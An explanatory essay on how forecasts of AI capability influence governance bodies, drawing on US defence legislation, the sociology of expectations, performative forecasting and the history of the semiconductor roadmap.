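# How forecasts of AI capability shape governance institutions

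## What AI forecasts are and which public bodies respond to them

A capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. People in the field call a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability a timeline. Companies that build AI, academics, small research groups and hobbyists on prediction websites all publish capability forecasts. Since 2023 governments have founded public bodies and passed laws partly to deal with AI systems that nobody has yet built. How much the forecasts influenced these decisions is an open question.

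On 18 December 2025, the US president signed the annual act that authorises military spending, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025). One section, for example, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires a committee of senior defence officials to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, and it does not specify whose forecasts the officials should analyse.

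### AGI and superintelligence

Congress had no settled definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to adopt. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* describes AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as humans, and says researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Language models drafted that review under human direction for the research organisation RAND. Large surveys of AI researchers use a stricter concept, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task.

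Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses almost the same wording. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead compare AI with humans in general, across "virtually all economically relevant domains", and acknowledge that this definition also lacks general agreement.

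Forecast dates depend on how the milestone is defined and how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently could shift the answer by ten to 15 years. Some forecasters therefore use narrower milestones, such as the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team working without AI.

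### Five kinds of forecast

Statements by developers are the least formal kind of forecast. Executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make them in essays, interviews and testimony, usually as judgements with some reasons. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, based a forecast on scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power. If these hold for another year or two, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The forecast depends heavily on that condition, and outsiders cannot inspect the unreleased models that inform an executive's view of whether it will hold.

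Expert surveys combine the judgements of many people who have published AI research. The organisers send them a questionnaire asking when they expect a defined milestone, then take the median of the replies. These surveys are slow and can lag behind changes in expert opinion. As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, although its median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than that of the survey a year before.

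To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks something measurable, estimates its growth rate, decides what level would count as the milestone and runs the line forward. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, do this with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U today, the milestone needs U*, and the doubling time is T, then

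time to milestone = T × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

In a hypothetical case where engineers now work at twice their old speed, T is six months and the milestone is a fivefold speed-up, the quantity must grow from 1 to 4, which takes two doublings, or one year. If the milestone is a seventeenfold speed-up instead, the same data give a wait of two years. The choice of milestone therefore matters as much as the measured trend. Lifland and colleagues had the same problem with an earlier measure, the length of coding task that a model can complete. They could not say what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

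The most influential trend data of late 2026 came from Anthropic's internal records, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed from August to October at the company's invitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

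Written scenarios tell the future as a story to show how one development might lead to another. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. A scenario's date may not be its writers' best guess. Several of the *AI 2027* team expected events to move more slowly, so one of the writers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is openly a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040.

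Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus combines estimates that its users submit. On Manifold, users trade with play money, and the market price serves as the estimate. Each question needs written rules for what counts as a yes, and these rules can differ, so two questions about "AGI" may concern different things.

| Kind | Source and date | Milestone | Forecast |
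|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Likely if scaling laws hold one or two more years |
| Expert survey | 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Extrapolated trend | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Written scenario | *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 if governments do not act |
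| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus and Manifold, June 2026 | AGI | 27% before 2028, 49% before 2030, 77% before 2040 |

The platform figures come from AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026), which was last updated in June, before METR's findings. The AI Futures Project gave the scenario date when it announced *AI 2040*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several methods for the trend, with medians from February 2027 to mid-2028.

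The earliest date in the table is twenty years before the survey median. Different milestones explain part of the gap and outdated survey answers probably explain more, but people also disagree about the same milestone when they have the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's findings into account and still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

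Surveys, platforms and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues see this as a stronger signal because they regard the methods as independent. The methods are only partly independent, because one small group produced both the trend forecast and the scenario in the table, the trend forecast relies on data from inside Anthropic, and platform users can read all of this before they enter a number.

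### The institutions, and a short chronology

Several kinds of public institution have to decide how to respond to AI forecasts. Testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine advanced models and must guess which abilities to test for next. Advisory panels summarise the evidence for governments, as in the International AI Safety Report, while legislative committees question witnesses and work on bills. Because statutes are harder to revise, a legislator who sets a threshold today must predict what models will be like when the rule applies. International summits mostly produce declarations and promises, though governments have also used them to launch new bodies.

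- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asks for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people sign, by the count of Roussel and colleagues.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches its AI Safety Institute.
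- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- 18 December 2025: The US defence act, with its order to study forecasts of AGI, becomes law.
- End of December 2025: The AI Futures Project moves its date for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports.
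- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down, and large AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord.
- November 2026: METR publishes its findings on Anthropic, and five days later the AI Futures Project brings its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes a US law that would include a speed limit on AI systems' improvement of themselves.

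### Four tests of influence

The forecasts in this list did not necessarily cause the institutions that followed them. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence, and the US defence committee can serve as a test case.

Speeches, impact assessments and the preambles of laws make it easy to check whether a forecast was cited, but citation is weak evidence of whether it influenced a decision. An official may quote a forecast to support a decision already made, or may be influenced by one and never mention it. The section on the committee mentions forecasts in general but cites none. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which follows a report in The Guardian, says only that Vice-President JD Vance "appeared" to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview about the AI arms race with China.

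A forecast published after a decision cannot have caused it, so timing can rule out influence. Coming before the decision is only weak evidence of influence, because forecasters publish all the time and some forecast precedes every decision. LegisTrack's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025) dates a Senate bill for a very similar defence committee to 31 July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*. That order is consistent with the forecast having influenced the bill, but it is equally consistent with the influence of anything else that worried senators that spring.

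The best evidence of whether a forecast altered the design of a body or rule is a comparison of drafts. The Senate bill, in the copy on congress.wiki, would have had the committee analyse the "current trajectory" of AI models. The act that passed has "forecasted trajectory" and adds "across multiple time horizons". Between July and December, the committee's job grew from describing a trend to forecasting where it would lead. Comparing drafts does not show who wanted the change, or whether a particular forecast prompted it.

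When most people say a forecast influenced a public body or rule, they mean that the body or rule would not have existed without the forecast. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to make comparisons with countries where officials gave the forecasts less attention, with other technologies, or with plans that predate the forecast. In the committee's case, Congress also asked for an assessment of how adversaries of the United States are pursuing AGI, and competition with China might have been reason enough to create some kind of committee. A forecast can therefore explain the work a body does even if the body would have existed without it.

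### Rival explanations

Amodei sees forecasts as timely warnings. He argues that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI may go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses. In his view, officials who judge by present systems will always underestimate what is coming. Sarma and colleagues draw a comparison with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Both arguments hold up even if the dates are rough, but so far the dates have been very rough. In under a year, the AI Futures Project went from expecting superintelligence in 2034 to giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A ministry that had based its plans on the earlier, December figure would have had to start again.

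To sceptics the forecasts look more like promotion, because a company that predicts immense power for its technology is also describing its product to investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about AI and its risks have come primarily from the companies. Amodei put his proposals to Congress less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). However, the same announcement included a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which seems unlikely to please shareholders. Warnings can also prompt responses that a company advertising its product would probably not want. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams'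 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

Governments may also use forecasts mainly to justify what they would have done anyway because of rivalry between states, pressure from industry or an alarming incident. In the United States, rivalry is the most likely of these explanations. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that it would give China an enormous advantage.

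Yet states would compete over a future technology only if they expected it to arrive. The game-theoretic model of Roussel and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. Two states each choose to race or to pause, depending on how harmful they believe a loss of control would be, how much the winner would gain, and how sure they are of what it takes to build superintelligence. In the model, greater certainty encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause serves a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Its optimism about a pause therefore deserves some caution, but the dependence on expectations does not rest on that optimism. If the dependence holds, a confident forecast of superintelligence could intensify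 the rivalry between states, so that rivalry would not make forecasts irrelevant.

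## Theories of how a forecast comes to bind people who did not make it

A government can join a race to superintelligence without believing that superintelligence is near, simply because its ministers think a rival government believes it. Companies, funding agencies and individual scientists face similar pressure. Even if they doubt a forecast, they may have to plan around it because their competitors or employers are doing so.

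Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how forecasts come to bind people who did not make them, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Its founders worked on chemistry, television and biotechnology rather than AI, and they cared less about whether predictions came true than about what people did with them in the meantime. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". The researchers did not put much trust in the predictions. The Expectations Network, a group of these scholars established in 2002, says in *About the network* that early hype often turns out "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

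### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people convert promises into requirements. He traced this in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the rise of membrane technology (thin barriers that separate substances) and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle.

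The cycle begins with a promise vague enough for many people to accept. A chemist might claim that membranes could one day replace distillation in much of industry. Agreeing requires little at this stage, while ignoring the claim is somewhat risky because a competitor may take it up. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of TS promises*, say that such promises help make a new technology appear necessary.

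Once a board or a funding agency has accepted the promise, people stop asking whether membranes could do the job and start setting requirements for their speed, selectivity and price. A chemist who used to plead for permission to study membranes now has a target to meet, and a laboratory with no membrane programme has to explain why.

The requirements also define a protected space, a project with its own money and staff, whose managers do not yet expect it to cover its costs. Van Lente found that expectations at AKZO both shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Researchers inside the space produce results and use them to make more specific promises, and the cycle starts again. According to Borup and Konrad, the gap between promise and actual work may shrink with each round, but does not always.

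A forecast can draw in people who did not make it by setting out roles for them. In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip described an expectation as a "prospective structure", an arrangement of roles that does not yet exist but that people begin to fill. Borup and Konrad similarly write of a "script" for how future developers and users should behave. AI forecasts often contain such scripts. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, includes a role for the US and Chinese governments.

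Konrad's 2006 study of electronic commerce and interactive television added the idea of a collective expectation, a belief so widely known in a field that people must reckon with it whether or not they share it. A civil servant who thinks AGI is decades away may still have to spend time and budget preparing to tell a parliamentary committee what the ministry will do if it comes sooner. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) also examines a feedback effect in which promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make them easier to keep, according to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026). The standard example is the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which led chip makers and their suppliers to plan for the same rate of progress.

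The cycle needs some adapting to apply to public bodies. The promise would be that AI systems will have a certain ability by a certain year, the requirement would be that the state must be able to test for it, and the protected space would be a testing unit with a budget and specialist staff. The US defence committee on AGI fits the middle step well, since Congress has required officials to study forecasts. Borup and Konrad allow for influence in either direction. In some areas of cleaner technology, governments may produce the expectations and try to enlist engineers, while elsewhere engineers try to enlist governments.

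It is less clear that the cycle works for warnings. Van Lente studied promises, and in 2004 Borup and Konrad thought that positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most technical fields. AI is unusual in this respect. In the subtitle of a piece in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about disruption and AI have "performed so well". A warning could plausibly go through the same steps, with a safety body as the protected space, but studies of membranes and television cannot establish that it does.

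The theory can be tested because it predicts an order of events. If a public body had its money and staff before anyone in government accepted the forecast, the promise did not create the space. The idea of collective expectations would be weaker if people who openly rejected a dominant forecast lost no funding, influence or access to ministers as a result.

Expectations can also collapse. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which a belief that had coordinated many people loses its influence, sometimes suddenly, and may later regain it. Brown and Michael find the usual account of these cycles circular, because observers take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young and then explain the hopes by its youth. Using this pattern to predict when enthusiasm for AI will fade therefore requires a measure of the technology's maturity that does not depend on the enthusiasm.

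### Certainty at a middle distance

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that the people most certain about a technology are often its users, who rely on knowledge about it without having seen how that knowledge was produced. Makers know how many things went wrong in the laboratory. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology have their own reasons to doubt it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high for the makers, dips for the users and rises again, so MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

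Brown and Michael looked for this pattern in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, by interviewing researchers, surgeons, regulators and others close to the field. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer had raised hopes that surgeons could soon use pig organs, and one leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, about a decade later, nearly everyone remembered those hopes as naive. Users had become less certain as they learned of difficulties that researchers already knew about, so the trough had narrowed.

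People drew different lessons from the failure. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to run into the same "brick walls". A kidney surgeon who admitted he had misjudged xenotransplantation still thought stem cells would move quite quickly, because putting a pig kidney into a human being was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells did not have that problem. Brown and Michael see a link between these differences and distance from primary research, but they quote only a handful of people, and this surgeon had himself done immunological work on xenotransplantation.

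One interview gives a concrete example of a forecast affecting the design of a public body. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner" when the regulatory body took shape. Its membership therefore included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, who would have been useful if the field had turned to transplanting cells into the brain. The forecast failed, but the committee still had the membership chosen to suit it. This is one official's recollection, and Brown and Michael warn that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit what happened later.

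Most officials who deal with AI use forecasts but do not produce them, so MacKenzie's pattern predicts that they will be more confident about AI timelines than the researchers who supply the forecasts. It also predicts that forecasts will lose their error bars between the technical paper and the ministerial briefing. Officials who regard the subject as a distraction from present harms would be on the far side of the trough and should be more doubtful. Finally, the pattern predicts that officials will become less certain as they gain direct experience, for instance by testing models themselves.

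Company executives complicate this, because they are close to the research and often sound very sure. Brown and Michael answer that a scientist can have two roles. She knows the uncertainties as a researcher, but as an entrepreneur she uses the research to attract investment and speaks with a user's confidence. She may voice her doubts in private and make forceful claims in public without feeling any contradiction. If that is right, officials who learn about AI mainly from executives' public statements hear the entrepreneur's confidence more than the researcher's doubts. Brown and Michael add that entrepreneurs gain from an early rise in share value, while a later failure usually hurts investors, patients and public policy makers.

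The amendment is persuasive, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always decide after the fact which role a confident scientist was playing. A fair test would privately ask model developers, officials who use forecasts and outside critics the same questions, then compare the width of each group's date ranges. If the officials gave the widest ranges, or if confidence simply increased with closeness to the research, the certainty trough would not describe AI policy.

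### Futures that whole institutions share

The theories described so far concern expectations about particular technologies. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim asked more broadly why countries build such different institutions around the same technology. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials had presented the state as a regulator that had to contain a dangerous technology, whereas in South Korea nuclear power stood for national development.

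Jasanoff and Kim called such shared pictures sociotechnical imaginaries. Barkett quotes their definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. The concept extends to feared futures, because a picture of what a country must avoid implies what it wants to protect.

The concept of an imaginary adds a moral element to the sociology of expectations, because an imaginary is a vision of how people ought to live and who should be in charge, as well as of what machines will do. Barkett stresses that once institutions have adopted a vision, people stop seeing it as one possibility among several, and the alternatives drop out of discussion without anyone having argued against them. The theory implies that the same AI timeline could lead one government to set up a regulator and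 another to fund a national champion. It would explain little if governments with very different political traditions responded to the same forecasts by creating near-identical bodies. It would also be in doubt if a country's picture of AI changed completely with each election, because an imaginary is supposed to be stable.

Jasanoff and Kim applied the idea to states, and Barkett extends it to AI companies in a reading of essays by two chief executives. He acknowledges that companies lack a state's democratic mandate and its power to coerce, but argues that their public visions also settle who has authority over a technology. He accepts the sceptic's point that such essays are ordinary signals to investors and regulators, but considers it incomplete because the essays also help create the role of trusted steward whose interests they then appear to express. Disclosure rules might be enough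 if the visions are only a communication strategy, but they would leave most of the problem in place if companies acquire authority by publishing them.

An imaginary can begin as what Stephen Hilgartner, who studied synthetic biology, called a vanguard vision, a future that a small group promotes before the wider society has accepted it. Barkett emphasises that such groups are close to the technology and claim the authority to define which futures are possible. Hilgartner's concept is useful for AI because it separates the stage when a few researchers and executives hold a belief from the later stage when ministries organise around it. It also implies that the path from one stage to the other can be traced through meetings, reports or people who change jobs. If officials held the view before the group promoted it, or reached it without contact with the group, the group did not lead them to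 it.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues that even hard-headed investors and finance ministers act on a picture of the future because they often have no better option. When nobody can calculate the probabilities, people choose a story that seems credible and act as if it were true. Beckert calls these stories fictional expectations, though he does not mean that they are false. According to the summary of his argument in *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan 2019), they coordinate people by giving them a common focus, influence the future by influencing present action, encourage innovation because imagination can go beyond existing reality, and lead to decisions about who gets resources.

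Which story a person finds credible depends on their circumstances. Beckert's *Woher kommen Erwartungen?* (Where do expectations come from?) lists seven social influences on expectations, including institutions, social networks and the tools people use to calculate, and then discusses power. A trend line is one of these calculating tools. A graph of AI progress with a date at the end gives an official something to put in a budget request, which an essay on deep uncertainty does not.

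Vague stories about a technology may last longest. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a technology with broad, ill-defined uses can survive disappointment because its promoters can change what they promise, whereas a narrow technology recovers less easily from failure. He regards AGI as an extreme case because its promises extend into an indefinite future and are almost impossible to check. His account fits the claim that AGI will transform civilisation, but not forecasts with a date and a defined milestone, several of which the AI Futures Project has published and had to revise in public.

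Decisions that changed with measurements but not with stories would be evidence against Beckert. Suppose a ministry's AI spending rose and fell with test results, but did not move when a popular scenario appeared without new data. The ministry would then be calculating, perhaps badly, and the concept of fictional expectations would not be needed to explain its spending.

### The case for preparing early

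Officials who wait for certainty before acting on a forecast are also taking a risk, though sociologists of expectations often write as if officials who act have been fooled. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

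Collingridge doubted that governments could get better forecasts, and instead recommended choices that are easy to reverse. For AI, that would favour creating a body whose remit ministers can easily change, rather than passing a detailed statute. The dilemma would no longer hold if regulators could easily correct technologies already in wide use, or if early predictions of harm were usually right.

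David Guston drew a more active conclusion, which he called anticipatory governance. His definition, quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves, begins "a broad-based capacity extended through society". The approach combines foresight about several possible futures, engagement with the public, and integration of social questions into laboratory work during the research. Guston distinguished anticipation from prediction and compared anticipation to physical exercise, which prepares the body for exertions that nobody can specify in advance. On this view, an AI testing organisation can be worth having even if every forecast of when AI capabilities will arrive is wrong. Guston's view would be weakened if governments that had practised in advance coped no better with a new technology than those that improvised.

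Official foresight may also not be independent of the claims already in circulation. *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino 2016), a study of the hype around graphene, points out that governance already relies heavily on many kinds of anticipation, including certain scientific articles as well as official foresight exercises. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* likewise describes technical developments as saturated with formal and informal anticipation. A government foresight unit will therefore hear many of the claims that investors and journalists hear, and its conclusions may seem to confirm those claims independently when they partly repeat them.

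Unlike Guston's exercise, a budget requires a date. Suppose a public body takes three years to build, and starting now costs 3 units more than starting in three years. If the body is ready when a dangerous capability arrives, it saves the public 20 units.

The extra money makes a difference only if the capability arrives in years 3 to 6. Before year 3 the body is not ready, even if the government starts now. After year 6 it is ready even if the government waits. So if p is the chance of arrival between years 3 and 6, starting now pays when

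20 × p > 3, that is, when p > 15%.

A new forecast can reverse the decision even if the actual danger, the cost and the quality of the body stay the same. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Forecast | Before year 3 | Years 3 to 6 | After year 6 | Expected saving from starting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | 10% | 25% | 65% | 5 units | Start now |
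| Later timeline | 5% | 10% | 85% | 2 units | Wait |
| Much earlier timeline | 80% | 12% | 8% | 2.4 units | Wait |

A shorter timeline can weaken the case for a new institution, though people usually assume the opposite. If the capability will probably arrive before the institution opens, the government should look for something quicker, such as giving an existing agency emergency powers.

Real forecasts can produce the same difficulty. The platform figures from June 2026 put the chance of AGI at 49% before 2030 and 77% before 2040, which leaves 28% for the 2030s. A body begun in January 2027 would open in January 2030, and one begun three years later would open in January 2033. If the 28% is spread evenly over the decade, the years 2030 to 2032 account for about 8%, and waiting is better. Starting in 2027 is better only if more than about 54% of the decade's probability falls in its first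 three years. That is quite possible, but the published figures do not show how the probability is distributed within the decade. The 49% chance of an earlier arrival gets the most attention, but it does not affect the choice between these two starting dates.

The 15% threshold is the extra cost divided by the saving. If readiness saved 100 units, the threshold would be 3%; if it saved 10, it would be 30%. Two officials who accept the same timeline can therefore reasonably disagree because one expects greater harm. They can also consider dates other than now and three years from now. If the extra cost builds up evenly at 1 unit a year, a one-year delay saves 1 unit and leaves a gap only between years 3 and 4, so the delay is worthwhile when the chance of arrival in that year is below 5%. The example also assumes that the body works as intended and that its existence does not change when the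 capability arrives.

### Forecasts that change their own odds

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about society can affect what it predicts. Scholars call such forecasts performative, though *Performativity Untangled* notes that the term "has meant many things to many scholars". Here it means only that publishing a forecast changes the chance that it comes true.

Publishing a forecast is often not enough to bind people who did not make it. *Performing performativity debates and concerns* (Bacchi, 2022) cites the philosopher Judith Butler's view that theoretical models bring about what they describe "only under certain conditions, and with no degree of predictability". Butler also allows for misfires and for "counterperformatives", where the model has the opposite effect. *Techniques of futuring* (Oomen, Hoffman and Hajer, 2022) examines the social processes and practices that let particular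 imagined futures have such effects. Somebody has to present the forecast convincingly, in a setting where the listeners can act on it.

*Performative Modes of Modeling the Future*, which compares two reports to the Club of Rome, describes predictive models as increasingly used to guide present decisions as well as to represent possible futures. Some forecasters want their predictions to be wrong, because a warning succeeds when people respond and the harm does not happen, though the forecaster may then look foolish.

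This raises the question of whether a public forecast about people who react to it can ever be correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that it can, under fairly general conditions. Suppose that a forecaster announces a chance a that AI will cause some serious harm, and that governments take more precautions the higher the number is. The true chance, h, is then

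h = 0.4 − 0.3a.

If the forecaster announces 0.40, precautions reduce the true chance to 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. The forecast has defeated itself. Announcing 0.28 instead does not help, because governments relax a little and the true chance rises to about 0.32. The only announcement that comes true is the one for which a and h are equal:

a = 0.4 − 0.3a, so a = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.31.

Grunberg and Modigliani's general argument is similar. It can be drawn as a graph with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both running from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. But to find that point, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react. That strength is the 0.3 in the example, and an AI forecaster would have to guess it.

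The condition about jumps matters for legislation because a legal trigger tied directly to a forecast can make an accurate forecast impossible, however skilled the forecaster. Suppose a law halts a project as soon as the official forecast of harm reaches 0.35, and a halt cuts the true chance of harm from 0.4 to 0.1. If the forecaster announces anything below 0.35, the chance stays at 0.4. If the forecaster announces 0.35 or more, the chance falls to 0.1. No published forecast can match the chance that results from it.

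Investment has the opposite effect, because a more confident forecast attracts more money and so makes the capability more likely. Suppose the chance that a new AI capability arrives by a certain date is 0.1 + 0.6a, where a is the announced probability. Announcing 0.10 gives a true chance of 0.16, and announcing 0.50 gives 0.40. The higher announcement makes the capability much more likely, even though the forecaster who made it seems overconfident. Only an announcement of 0.25 equals the chance it produces.

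If investors act as a herd, more than one forecast can be right. Suppose they fund a project only when the forecast chance of success is at least 0.5, and the actual chance is 0.7 with their money and 0.2 without it. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2 would then both be correct. The forecast's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the forecaster foresaw the outcome or helped to cause it, and a company that would profit from success has a reason to prefer the higher number.

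When a developer forecasts that very powerful AI systems are two years away, investors may provide more money, which brings the systems closer, and governments may add precautions, which make harm less likely. Whether publishing the forecast makes people safer overall depends on which response is stronger and which comes first. If rival states respond by racing to build the systems, both responses could increase the danger.

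A forecast has no performative effect if the outcome would be the same whatever anyone announced. This is hard to check because the developments that increase the danger also lead forecasters to raise their estimates, so the two would rise together even if nobody read the forecasts. A convincing test needs similar places or periods with the same evidence but different levels of publicity for the forecasts.

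Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by attaching a condition. A forecast of "a 40% chance if nobody responds" can remain correct when people do respond. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher is conditional on no deliberate slowdown. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

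## Technical promises that became public programmes

Forecasts about older technologies are easier to judge than current forecasts about AI because the dates they predicted have passed. Governments funded and staffed programmes based on optimistic forecasts about computer chips, nanotechnology and, in the 1980s, AI. AI research had lost funding in the 1970s after a pessimistic assessment in Britain.

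### Moore's law and the chip industry's timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, worked out how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) a manufacturer could put on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor. The number was then about 50. According to Futurism's *The Semiconductor Industry Is Anticipating The End of Moore’s Law*, he predicted that it would reach 1,000 by 1970 and that the price per transistor would fall by 90%. The predicted growth in transistors was close to a doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, according to the trade magazine Dataweek.

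American chip makers turned this extrapolation into a shared plan when they were losing the memory-chip market to Japan. In 1987 they formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, to which the federal government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half its budget. *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' account by Spencer and Seidel from about 1995, describes how some 20 planners organised workshops between June 1987 and March 1988 to set out what US manufacturers would need to be competitive by 1990–93. The results became the basis of the consortium's first five-year plan. The roadmap determined what SEMATECH worked on but did not create it, since the two took shape together.

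The industry needed common dates because a new generation of chips requires new printing machines, materials, packaging and test equipment, which come from different suppliers. A supplier whose machine is ready two years early has nobody to sell it to. Printing machines took so long to develop that planners in 1987 had to choose quickly for factories to make features 0.35 micrometres wide by 1993.

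The federal government joined the planning in 1988, when Congress created a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors with members from industry and government. The committee's reports brought in extra research money, mainly from the Department of Defense. Participants in a 1991 workshop considered whether the industry could get about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. Many people in the industry thought it could, but were unsure that doing so would be profitable. The advisory committee handed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Moore chaired the association's technology committee, which turned his own forecast into an official timetable.

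The association's roadmap of 1992 looked 15 years ahead. Almost 300 people from companies, universities and government met to update it in 1994, and they assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years. Over 15 years that gives

4⁵ = 1,024,

so the roadmap had memory chips growing from 64 megabits in 1995 to 64 gigabits in 2010. Doubling every year, as Moore first expected, would have multiplied complexity by about 33,000 over the same period, and his rate of 1975 by about 180. "Moore's law" had become the name of whatever rate the industry planned around.

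Many experts doubted that even this rate could continue. Spencer and Seidel report that the planners kept it because "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". This is a clear example of a collective expectation, since even the doubters accepted the rate. Maintaining it cost only about $1 million a year. The government used the roadmap to help set its research priorities. SEMATECH's directors started new work on chip design, testing and packaging in 1993 after the roadmap showed that the industry had neglected them.

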